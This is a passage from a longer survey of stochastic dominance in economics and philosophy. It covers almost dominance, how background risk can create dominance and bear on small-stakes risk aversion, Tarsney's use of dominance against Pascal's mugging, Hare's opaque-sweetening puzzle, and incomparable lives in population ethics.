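The method's main advance is that it works in several dimensions. Müller and Wiesel compare sunshine in Rome and the German town of Siegen, treating each day as a list of 24 hourly measurements. Rome doesn't dominate Siegen, but its coefficient was between 0.11 and 0.16 each year from 2004 to 2024. An earlier method had shown only that the coefficient for 2020 was at most 0.525. A coefficient of 0.16 means that Rome ranks higher for anyone whose value for an extra unit of sunshine varies by at most a factor of about six across circumstances.

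Another example compares two pairs of normally distributed variables. One pair has higher means, but dominance is impossible because the variances differ. The coefficient is zero on a coarse grid of 16 boxes, as if dominance held, but it is positive on a grid of 64. Range and Østerdal had studied the same example and found dominance on finer grids as well, because they saved time by ignoring probabilities below one in a million, including those in the tails that rule out dominance.

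### Who chooses the threshold?

Almost dominance brings back the assumptions about utility that first-order dominance avoids, because whoever sets the threshold decides which utility functions to ignore. For example, the threshold may limit the ratio of a utility function's steepest slope to its flattest. With logarithmic utility, this ratio equals the ratio of the highest income to the lowest. In Canada in 2020, the mean income of the top tenth of women was 18 times that of the poorest tenth, so a limit of 5 would exclude logarithmic utility, one of the most common utility functions in economics.

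Dominance left some of the Canadian comparisons unranked, including that of women's incomes in 2015 and 2020. If everyone received the mean income of their tenth, the violation ratio for 2020 over 2015 would be 0.13, and the limit on slopes would be 6.6. The only loss was at the top, so to prefer 2015 one would have to value some income near the top more than six times as much as some income lower down, which few people would do.

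For men, the same calculation ranks 2015 above 2020, with a violation ratio of 0.31. Eight of the ten income groups had higher incomes in 2020, but the top tenth lost $34,595 on average, more than twice the combined gains of those eight. The ranking is guaranteed only for people who value a dollar at most 2.2 times as much at one income as at another. Anyone who thinks a dollar matters five times as much to the poorest tenth as to the richest has no reason to accept it, even though 0.31 looks like a moderate violation.

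In more than one dimension, the limit on slopes also applies between dimensions. This is reasonable when comparing an hour of sunshine in the morning with one in the afternoon. With income and health, however, it would mean comparing a dollar with a step on a health scale, and changing the unit from dollars to thousands of dollars would change the coefficient. Müller and Wiesel's general theorem allows other costs and another benchmark in place of the sum of the means, but someone has to choose them, as with the weights of an index.

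Researchers can report the coefficient and the slopes it allows instead of setting a threshold. Readers can then check whether their own views fall within the limit.

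## How does background risk make one gamble dominate another?

People who choose between two gambles usually face other risks, such as losing their job or seeing their home fall in value. Adding the same independent risk to both gambles preserves dominance, and it can also make one gamble dominate the other when neither did before.

Let one gamble pay 1, 2 or 5 with equal chance, and another 0, 3 or 4. Neither dominates, because the first is worse at the middle rank and better at the other two. Now add a coin toss that pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails. The six equally likely totals, in order, are:

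| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble plus coin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Second gamble plus coin | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first gamble plus the coin dominates the second plus the coin. Mao, Wang and Zhao use this example in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws* to show that one gamble may dominate another once we count other risks, even if neither dominates the other on its own.

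### A higher mean is enough

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that this can happen whenever the means differ:

If X and Y have finite means and E[X] > E[Y], then there is a random variable Z, independent of both, such that X + Z strictly first-order dominates Y + Z.

If all the moments of X and Y are finite, Z can have finite moments too. Adding a further independent risk to Z preserves the dominance. Conversely, independent noise can make X strictly dominant only if X has the higher mean.

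To see the idea of the proof, let D(x) be Y's distribution function minus X's, which is positive where X does better. The area under D is the difference between the means. After we add noise with density g, the gap between the two distribution functions at a total of t is

∫ D(x) g(t − x) dx.

If g is nearly constant over the range of payoffs, every part of D gets nearly the same weight, so the weighted area is positive because the unweighted area is. The density must therefore change little relative to its own height wherever that range falls, even far out in the tails, and such a density is hard to find. Pomatto and colleagues start with normal noise of large variance and, with a small probability, add one or more shocks that thicken the tails.

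The background noise can be large compared with the gamble. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, one construction uses noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 to make accepting the gamble dominate rejecting it.

The result has a second-order version. If X and Y have equal means and finite variances, and X has the lower variance, then some independent noise Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. In the earlier example, a person with square-root utility preferred an equal chance of 2, 4 or 24 to an equal chance of 0, 10 or 20, even though the first gamble has the higher variance. Adding suitable background noise to both gambles makes the second dominate the first in the second order.

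These theorems also restrict how people can price gambles. Suppose that someone's price for two independent gambles together is always the sum of the separate prices, and that a dominant gamble never has a lower price. If X has a higher mean than Y, then

price(X) + price(Z) = price(X + Z) ≥ price(Y + Z) = price(Y) + price(Z),

so X's price is at least as high as Y's. Pomatto and colleagues show that, if a certain dollar costs a dollar, every price must equal the gamble's mean. If prices have to respect only mean-preserving spreads, they must equal the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance.

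### B and C with Laplace noise

B's mean is 1.25 higher than C's, so there must be some noise that makes B dominate C. Laplace noise with scale s has density e^(−|z|/s)/(2s), which peaks at zero and falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from zero. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.41s.

For any total t at or below 15, the chance that B + Z is at most t is ½e^(t/s) times the mean of e^(−B/s), and the same formula applies to C. In the left tail, B is therefore ahead only if the mean of e^(−B/s) is below the mean of e^(−C/s):

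| Scale s | Mean of e^(−B/s) | Mean of e^(−C/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| 50 | 0.602 | 0.608 |

The condition fails at s = 20 and holds at s = 50. The two means are equal at a scale of about 30.4.

Checking the left tail is enough. C is ahead between 15 and 25, and B between 25 and 40, so the worst noise for B is one that gives the lower range as much extra weight as possible. Laplace noise does this most strongly in the left tail, where its density rises at its fastest rate throughout. At s = 50, B + Z therefore dominates C + Z at every total:

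| Chance of a total at or below | B, s = 20 | C, s = 20 | B, s = 50 | C, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.23% | 1.19% | 11.08% | 11.18% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 48.3% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 82.9% | 85.4% | 68.3% | 69.6% |

Without noise, only C guarantees the 20 that the person needs for the rent. With noise of scale 50, the chance of having at least 20 is 55.2% with B and 54.6% with C. C no longer guarantees any amount, and B's possible payment of 40 can offset a loss from the noise.

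In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a test that works for noise of any shape. The test divides X's average gain over Y by its average shortfall, as in the measures of almost dominance. X + Z dominates Y + Z if this ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the noise density can change across the range of payoffs. For B and C the ratio is 1.5, the same as the limit on how much the slope of utility could vary, because the noise density weights the gaps between the curves just as the slope of a utility function does. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since with Laplace noise it requires a scale above about 62, and dominance already holds at smaller scales.

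### Why the tails must fall slowly

No bounded noise can make B dominate C. If the noise ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, the worst possible total is −985 with B and −980 with C, so C is better for someone who must avoid a total below −980.

Normal noise is unbounded, but it also cannot make B dominate C, however large its variance. Consider a person with utility −e^(−x/20), who prefers C. Adding independent noise Z multiplies the expected utility of both gambles by the same number, the mean of e^(−Z/20). This number is finite when Z is normal, so the person still prefers C, and B cannot dominate.

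Laplace noise of scale 50 makes the person's expected utility minus infinity with either gamble, so expected utility no longer ranks the two. The theorem linking dominance to agreement covers only utility functions with finite expectations, so adding the noise excludes the most cautious people from the comparison rather than making them prefer B.

Pomatto and colleagues reply that such tails are common, since the exponential and gamma distributions have them. They suggest considering only utility functions that grow or fall no faster than some power of money, which keeps expected utilities finite when the noise has finite moments of every order.

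### Which rankings survive noise?

An analyst who recommends investments rarely knows what other risks the investors face. Mao and colleagues therefore ask when a ranking of investments, or the lack of one, stays the same after the analyst adds an independent risk to them or multiplies them by an independent positive risk, such as an uncertain exchange rate.

First- and second-order dominance survive both. A lack of dominance may not, as shown by the opening example, where the distribution functions cross twice. But it does survive if the distribution functions cross only once and all payoffs and totals stay within a bounded range. The distribution functions of B and C cross once, so only unbounded noise can make one dominate the other.

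Mao and colleagues use these properties to choose between rules that lie between first- and second-order dominance. Such rules let the value of an extra dollar rise with income, but limit how much it can rise. If the limit is a constant factor, dominance survives both adding and multiplying by independent noise. If the limit grows exponentially with the difference between two incomes, dominance survives added noise, and when the curves cross once, added noise can't create dominance where there was none. If the limit is based on a power of the incomes, the same holds for multiplying by noise. No rule of this kind has all these properties. When Mao and colleagues compared US value funds with the Dow Jones Index from 2014 to 2024, a noticeable number of funds dominated the index only when the comparison included background risk.

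### Turning down small gambles

Many people refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility can explain this only by implying that people would also refuse implausibly good gambles. For instance, if a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every wealth level below $300,000, the theory implies that they would also turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000 at any wealth level below $290,000. Economists responded with theories in which people dislike even small risks.

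Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that such theories are not enough to explain small-stakes risk aversion. Under plausible background risk, nobody can turn down small favourable gambles while both respecting first-order dominance and taking the background risk into account.

Their theorem compares the riskiness R of a gamble X with the "exponential size" S of the background risk. R, a measure Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008, solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1. For the $11/$10 gamble, R is about $110. S is 1 divided by the fastest proportional rate at which the background risk's density rises. For Laplace noise, S equals the scale parameter. If X is bounded and has a positive mean, and R ≤ S, accepting X dominates refusing it.

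In the proof, let G be the distribution function of the background wealth. Accepting X is dominant if the average of G(a − X) is at most G(a) for every a, that is, if someone with utility −G(−x) would accept X at any level of wealth. When R ≤ S, this person is no more risk averse at any level of wealth than someone with utility −e^(−x/R), who is indifferent to X, so this person would accept X.

The calculation for B and C also depended only on how fast the density rises, so B dominates C under any background risk with an exponential size above 30.4. The standard deviations that make accepting an even gamble dominant are:

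| Win / lose | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, wealth never below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 / $500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |

The last column assumes a mean wealth of $100,000 and counts any total below zero as zero. This floor allows normally distributed background risk to produce dominance, because the far left tail no longer affects the comparison. Without a floor, any bounded background risk would fail to produce dominance, as it did for B and C.

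A $100,000 investment in an index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet in a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, rejected a hypothetical $550/$500 gamble. Mu and colleagues think that even short-term risks make these rejections inconsistent, but whether they do depends on the shape of the risk. If the background risk is normally distributed and mean wealth is $10 million, their formula requires a standard deviation of about $235,000, or 2.3% of wealth. This is more than a stock portfolio of that size usually moves in a day, but much less than it moves in a year.

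Giving up dominance seems a drastic way to explain these refusals. Mu and colleagues conclude that people must be judging the gamble in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. Even the 1992 version of prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's own parameter estimates, implies that people would accept the $11/$10 gamble once the standard deviation of the background risk reaches about $43 to $61, depending on the risk's shape.

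### Dominance in place of expected value

Tarsney, who found the effect of background risk independently, wants to use it to replace expected value as a guide to choice. Under this proposal, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. Tarsney's CV (2025) lists a later paper on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs* as of August 2025.

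The question is motivated by gambles that offer tiny chances of vast payoffs. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you doubt the promise, the stranger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. By similar reasoning, a charity might have to give up saving many people now for a tiny chance of securing a huge future population.

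Tarsney applies dominance to the total value of the world, which is the payoff of the choice plus a background value that the choice does not affect. Suppose that an option has a 50% chance of costing one life and a smaller chance, p, of saving some number of lives. The background is Laplace noise with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. The option beats doing nothing when p exceeds:

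| Lives saved if it succeeds | By expected value | By dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two theories give nearly the same result for the modest payoff, but for the large one, dominance requires a chance twelve times as high. Raising the payoff further hardly lowers this requirement.

Suppose you can either save 10 lives for certain or take a chance p of saving an astronomical number. The long shot raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most p. Saving 10 lives raises it by the chance that the background falls short of that total by 10 or less. If the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, this chance is roughly 10⁻⁸ for totals near the centre. When p is well below that, the long shot cannot dominate, however many lives it might save, so you may give the mugger your wallet but are not required to.

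A reader of *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* had expected an argument against taking such wagers, and asked whether to pay $5 to someone who threatens to torture a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people. Tarsney's theory gives no fixed answer, because the threshold depends on how uncertain we are about the background. Tarsney thinks the middle half of our probability distribution for the background should span at least a billion lives. It could span far more, since we don't know how large the universe is, how many sentient beings it contains, or whether their lives are good on average. If it spanned 10³⁰ lives, we would have to let 10 people die for a 10⁻²⁸ chance of saving 10⁵² lives. Tarsney accepts such results, arguing that the case for dominance is stronger than our intuitions about long shots. But whether the theory lets us refuse an extreme wager then depends on an estimate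 that nobody can make with much confidence.

### Should distant galaxies affect a choice?

Tarsney uses an imaginary case to answer the objection that it seems odd for uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies, whom we can never affect, to determine whether to take a risk here. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. With nothing else at stake, either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that after he chooses, a box will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. A negative total means unhappy years. The gamble now stochastically dominates the safe option. For example, its chance of giving at least 100 happy years is 50.2%, against 50% for the safe option.

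The advantage at each total is small, here 0.2 percentage points, because the noise has spread the gamble's average advantage over a much wider range of totals. That average is still 50 years, and Methuselah has no reason to prefer the safe option at any of these totals.

The argument is less secure for distant galaxies than for Methuselah. Methuselah will live through the total, so it makes sense to add the box's years to the others. Adding the background also makes sense for a utilitarian who cares about the total value of the world. But for someone who cares about the difference their own action makes, the background cancels out and the dominance disappears.

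### When the background is not independent

The theory also requires the background to be independent of the payoff, and often it may not be. Suppose a project does good worth two lives if insects are conscious and harm worth one life if they are not, and the two possibilities are equally likely. With the independent background from the table, the project easily dominates doing nothing. But if insects are conscious, the rest of the world may also contain much more value.

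Dominance fails if the background is on average more than about 114 lives better when the project succeeds than when it fails. Very low totals then occur mainly when insects are not conscious, which is also when the project does harm, so the project makes those totals more likely. If the background is instead worse when the project succeeds, dominance fails once the difference exceeds about 117 lives, because the project then makes very high totals less likely.

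More independent uncertainty would help, since for small payoffs the limit is about 0.69 times the scale of the noise. But the value of the world could change by far more than that depending on whether insects are conscious and on other questions about which beings matter and how much.

### Options that stay unranked

Without enough background uncertainty, Tarsney's theory rules out few choices. It allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because neither dominates the other. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to say that one option is better than another only if it dominates. Sempere would keep expected value and use dominance only when expected values fail, for instance because they are infinite.

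Tarsney also offers a more modest conclusion that avoids this objection. Expected utility theory and rank-dependent theories already forbid choosing a dominated option. So anyone who accepts one of them, cares about the total value of the world and has enough independent background uncertainty must choose almost as if maximising expected value in ordinary cases, even if they are very averse to risk. For long shots below the threshold, their choice can still depend on their attitude to risk.

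## Should dominance be obeyed when some outcomes cannot be compared?

Any two sums of money can be ranked, but a week hiking in the mountains and a week by the sea may not be. A person can prefer neither holiday to the other without being indifferent between them. One test is to add $10 to one of the holidays. If the two were equally good, the $10 would make that holiday better. If the person still has no preference, whichever holiday comes with the $10, the two are incomparable.

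In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare turned this into a puzzle that philosophers call "opaque sweetening". A coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for the mountains and which holds one for the sea. One box also contains $10:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Mountains | Sea |
| Bonus box | Sea + $10 | Mountains + $10 |

You know all this, but not how the coin landed. Does rationality require you to take the bonus box?

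### The chances and the states

The bonus box stochastically dominates the plain one. Both boxes give an even chance of something at least as good as the mountains and an even chance of something at least as good as the sea, but only the bonus box can give you a holiday with $10. If the bonus box's contents were swapped, so that it held the mountains and $10 on heads and the sea and $10 on tails, it would be $10 better than the plain box however the coin landed. The swap doesn't change the chance of any outcome, so by Stochasticism the bonus box is also better without the swap.

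But in each state, you have no preference between the boxes' contents. On heads, you would be choosing between the mountains and the sea with $10, and on tails, between the sea and the mountains with $10. You can therefore be certain that you would have no preference for the bonus box if you looked inside both. Under Hare's principle of Recognition, you may then take either. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a similar principle, Statewise Maximality: if in every state you may lack a preference for one gamble's outcome, you may lack a preference for that gamble.

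### Deriving the swap

Ralf Bader defended dominance in 2018. Following Kenny Easwaran, he held that if one gamble stochastically dominates another, we can rearrange the first gamble's outcomes among equally likely states so that it is at least as good as the second in every state. Dominance then follows from transitivity and the two premises used earlier to compare B with A, statewise dominance and Stochasticism. Most of the dispute is about Stochasticism, which Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield reject for incomparable outcomes.

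Francis and Gustafsson try to derive the swap from weaker assumptions about incomparable outcomes. They also assume transitivity, along with two other premises. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, we can compare two gambles while ignoring any state in which they have the same outcome. The other premise applies when one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect that the person cares about. In that case, the person doesn't mind which of two equally likely states brings the better outcome and which brings the worse.

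A week in hospital is worse than either holiday in every respect. Consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountains | Sea | Hospital |
| 2 | Hospital | Sea | Mountains |
| 3 | Sea | Hospital | Mountains |
| 4 | Sea | Mountains | Hospital |

Each step down the table swaps a holiday with the hospital and leaves the other state unchanged, so the person is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, they are indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give the hospital in state 3, so we can ignore that state and conclude that the mountains in state 1 and the sea in state 2 are as good as the sea in state 1 and the mountains in state 2.

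A critic could reject the premise about unequal outcomes, but would then have to say that it can matter whether heads brings a holiday and tails a hospital bed, or the reverse. Francis and Gustafsson think this would mean giving up almost all reasoning based on probabilities. The Sure-Thing Principle is easier to doubt. The choices Allais described violate it, and rank-dependent utility allows those choices while still satisfying dominance. People who accept that theory need another reason to take the bonus box.

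### Can the statewise view be defended?

Defenders of the statewise view usually argue that you may defer to a better-informed version of yourself. You know that you would not prefer the bonus box if you could see into the boxes, so they conclude that you need not prefer it now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference is often mistaken. Suppose one gamble gives you the sea plus $10 on heads and only the sea on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, although you would certainly not be once you knew how the coin had landed. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. If you knew how the coin had landed, you would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but at bad odds you should still refuse both.

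Someone who holds the statewise view could defer to their informed self only about what is *permissible*. On this version, if your informed self could permissibly take an option in every state, you may take it now. Neither example is a problem for this rule. It is clearly correct when all outcomes are comparable, because an option that is permissible in every state is at least as good as the others in every state. This version seems the best defence available, but it can still give strange results when outcomes are incomparable.

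Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves both. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and so is each extra matchstick, and she is neutral about risk. But she has no preference for or against some trades, such as giving up 2 marbles for 4 matchsticks, or 4 matchsticks for 4 marbles. She can choose one of two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick gamble | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
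| Marble gamble | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

The matchstick gamble is worth nothing on average and the marble gamble is worth one marble, so Mira should prefer the marble gamble. But compared with the matchstick gamble, it leaves her with 4 more matchsticks and 2 fewer marbles on heads, and 4 more marbles and 4 fewer matchsticks on tails. She doesn't prefer its result in either state, so on the statewise view she may choose the matchstick gamble. Lederman adds that under deferentialism, the most developed theory of this kind, Mira may even refuse a coin toss that pays 100 matchsticks on heads and costs one on tails. Hare set out that theory but rejected it.

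Another defence is that preferring the bonus box is pointless because it can't get you anything you prefer. Francis and Gustafsson answer that you care about particular features of the outcomes. For hiking, the plain box is better on heads and the bonus box is better on tails, by the same amount. The same is true of swimming, with heads and tails reversed. For money, the bonus box is $10 better either way, so the plain box isn't better overall in any respect you care about.

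They also argue that if only the final outcome matters, states in which you have no preference should simply be ignored. A gamble that is better in one state and worse in none would then be preferable. This leads to a cycle:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountains + $10 | Sea | Mountains |
| 2 | Mountains | Mountains + $10 | Sea |
| 3 | Sea | Mountains | Mountains + $10 |

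Gamble 1 is $10 better than gamble 2 in state 1, and you have no preference in the other two states. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. Bader had tried to make this argument with an example that did not quite work. Statewise Maximality itself avoids the cycle because it only ever permits you to lack a preference.

### Repairing the definition of dominance

The claim that Bader took from Easwaran is not true in general. Philosophers usually test for dominance by comparing only the chances of doing at least as well as each outcome x. P passed that test against Q earlier, even though no coupling puts P above Q. Russell gives a similar example and concludes that the usual test is wrong when outcomes are incomparable. Testing every upper set gives the right result there, but Russell shows that this can also fail when one good is infinitely more important than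 another.

Lexy cares about love and money, and any increase in love matters more to her than any amount of money. The amount of love in her life will be a random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever she does. She sees a $100 bill on the ground and can take it or leave it.

Taking the money is obviously better, but the upper-set rule counts the two options as equally good. Every upper set consists of all outcomes above some level of love, perhaps with one or both of the outcomes at exactly that level. The chance of landing exactly on a given level is zero, so the upper set for level x has probability 1 − x whether Lexy takes the money or leaves it, and each option therefore dominates the other.

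Russell repairs the definition by using couplings. P dominates Q when some coupling makes P's outcome at least as good as Q's with probability 1. Taking the bill dominates leaving it, because we can pair each level of love with itself. Leaving it does not dominate taking it, because Lexy would need strictly more love without the $100 than with it in every pair. Her average amount of love would then have to be higher without the money, but it is 1/2 either way.

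By Strassen's theorem, the repaired definition differs from the upper-set definition only in unusual cases such as Lexy's. The repair doesn't resolve Hare's puzzle. The bonus box passes the new test because we can pair each holiday with the same holiday plus $10, but passing matters for choice only if Stochasticism is true.

### Can a gamble be better if none of its outcomes is?

Many people who would take the bonus box still accept a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, on which one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The bonus box meets this condition because the mountains with $10 are better than the mountains alone, even though the two outcomes occur in different states. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the principle is consistent with stochastic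 dominance.

But Negative Dominance conflicts with another standard principle. Suppose Mira can play a coin-toss game in which she wins 4 matchsticks and loses 2 marbles on heads, or loses 2 matchsticks and wins 4 marbles on tails. She prefers neither result to what she already has, so by Negative Dominance she should not prefer playing to not playing. Yet on average she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept for certain.

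Lederman was at first inclined to blame the averages, which hide the fact that every gain comes with a loss. The average would be the same if Mira won 4 of each on heads and lost 2 of each on tails, a much less puzzling game. However, the conflict remains if we take averages only when a single good varies, and add the Independence axiom. Independence says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change how they rank. The argument has four steps:

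1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing 4 matchsticks. The same goes for 4 marbles.
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that makes her win 4 matchsticks, lose 4 matchsticks, win 4 marbles or lose 4 marbles.
3. Now add 4 marbles to the result where she loses matchsticks, and 4 matchsticks to the result where she loses marbles. This improves the die game, so she prefers it to what she has.
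4. Two of the four results now include winning 4 marbles, with either no change in matchsticks or a loss of 4. An even chance of these two is worth 4 marbles minus 2 matchsticks. The other two results are similarly worth 4 matchsticks minus 2 marbles. By Independence, the improved die game is as good as the original coin toss, so she should prefer the coin toss to what she has.

Lederman shows that the problem persists under weaker assumptions, which allow Mira to be risk averse or to value each extra marble less than the last.

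One response is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence, and Lederman develops a theory that does so. Another is to keep Independence and explain why Negative Dominance fails. Suppose Mira can't decide whether a marble is worth 3 matchsticks or a matchstick is worth 3 marbles. In the first case, the two results of the coin toss are worth −2 and 10 matchsticks. In the second, they are worth 10 and −2 marbles. The game is worth 4 matchsticks on average in the first case and 4 marbles in the second, so she can be sure it is good without knowing which result is the good one.

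Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with a more familiar example. A job offers a choice of two contracts. One is a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and the other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly would choose the fixed package, even if they can't rank it against either of the packages the coin toss could give them.

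### Incomparable lives

The same problem arises for societies. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, and that a slightly higher income would not change this. Consider two lotteries that affect only Ana and Ben:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ana is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ana is a banker, Ben is an artist |
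| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, and Ana earns $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give Ben an even chance of each life. Lottery 2 gives Ana the same chances with a possible raise, so her prospects under it dominate those under lottery 1. An ex ante Pareto principle is a rule for comparing lotteries by people's prospects before the coin toss. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak version, Personal Good, which applies only if each person is equally likely to exist in both lotteries. Under Personal Good, a lottery is better if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, so lottery 2 is better.

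But no outcome of lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of lottery 1. Suppose that replacing one person's life with an incomparable one makes the outcomes for society incomparable too. Then an artist and a banker are incomparable with two artists, and also with two bankers. A raise of $1,000 should not change this. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better than lottery 1.

The rule that a change is better whenever someone gains and nobody gets a worse life leads to a cycle, just as the similar rule for states did. It therefore cannot support the objection that two artists with a raise are better than an artist and a banker because Ana gains and Ben's new life is not worse.

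One of the "lives" can also be nonexistence. The range of critical levels from 0 to 15 discussed earlier leaves it open whether adding someone with an income of 12 makes society better. Suppose that in one lottery, a coin decides which of two people will exist, with an income of 12. In the other, both exist on heads, with incomes of 12 and 13, and neither exists on tails. At critical level c, the first lottery is worth 12 − c and the second is worth 12.5 − c on average, so the second is better throughout the range. But the heads outcome, with two people, is better than one person at 12 only if c is below 13, and the tails outcome, with no one, is better only if c is above 12. Neither outcome of the second lottery is better than an outcome of the first throughout the range, so the range violates Negative Dominance.

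Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show how such views arise. They rank lotteries by whether every utility function in a set agrees. Together with a similar Pareto principle and some basic axioms, this rule leads to a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels.

### What has to go?

Tarsney and colleagues present their result as an argument that lives are comparable. Anyone who disagrees has to reject Personal Good, Negative Dominance, or one of the background assumptions.

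Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two people gets slightly more than 1 while the other gets nothing, and another gives both people 1 or both nothing. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but an egalitarian may prefer the second because it always treats the two equally. Bader, who noticed the conflict independently, would also give up Personal Good. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that these objections have no obvious connection to incomparability, and they consider it more natural for defenders of incomparability to reject Negative Dominance.

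Those who reject Negative Dominance could accept a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The better outcome can differ between completions, as with Mira's coin toss. But anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject the statewise view in Hare's puzzle, because that view implies it.

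Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict even when all lives are comparable, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose that groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on come into existence in sequence, with a 1/3 chance of stopping after each group. Lives in the last group are worth −1, and lives in the earlier groups are worth 1. Anyone who exists therefore has a 2/3 chance of a good life. But the last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups together, so the total is always −1. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives, so anyone who exists has only a 1/3 chance of a good life, but the total is always 1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, while Negative Dominance, combined with total utilitarianism, implies that it is not. At least one of the two principles therefore has exceptions, which makes it easier to give one up in the finite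 cases too.

Tarsney and colleagues also use Personal Good to extend a complete ranking of outcomes to lotteries. They assume stochastic dominance and transitivity, and that for any outcome there is an equally good one with different people. Given a lottery that depends on a coin toss, we can replace everyone in its tails outcome with different people in an equally good outcome. We can then move all of them to heads, alongside the people already there, leaving nobody on tails. The move doesn't change anyone's prospects, so by Personal Good the lottery is as good as before. If we do the same to a second lottery, the two lotteries differ only on heads, so we can compare them by comparing their heads outcomes.

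The method works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. If every pair of outcomes has a ranking, so does every pair of these lotteries. This is a problem for the view that only stochastic dominance can rank lotteries, which is the starting point of Tarsney's own theory of background risk.
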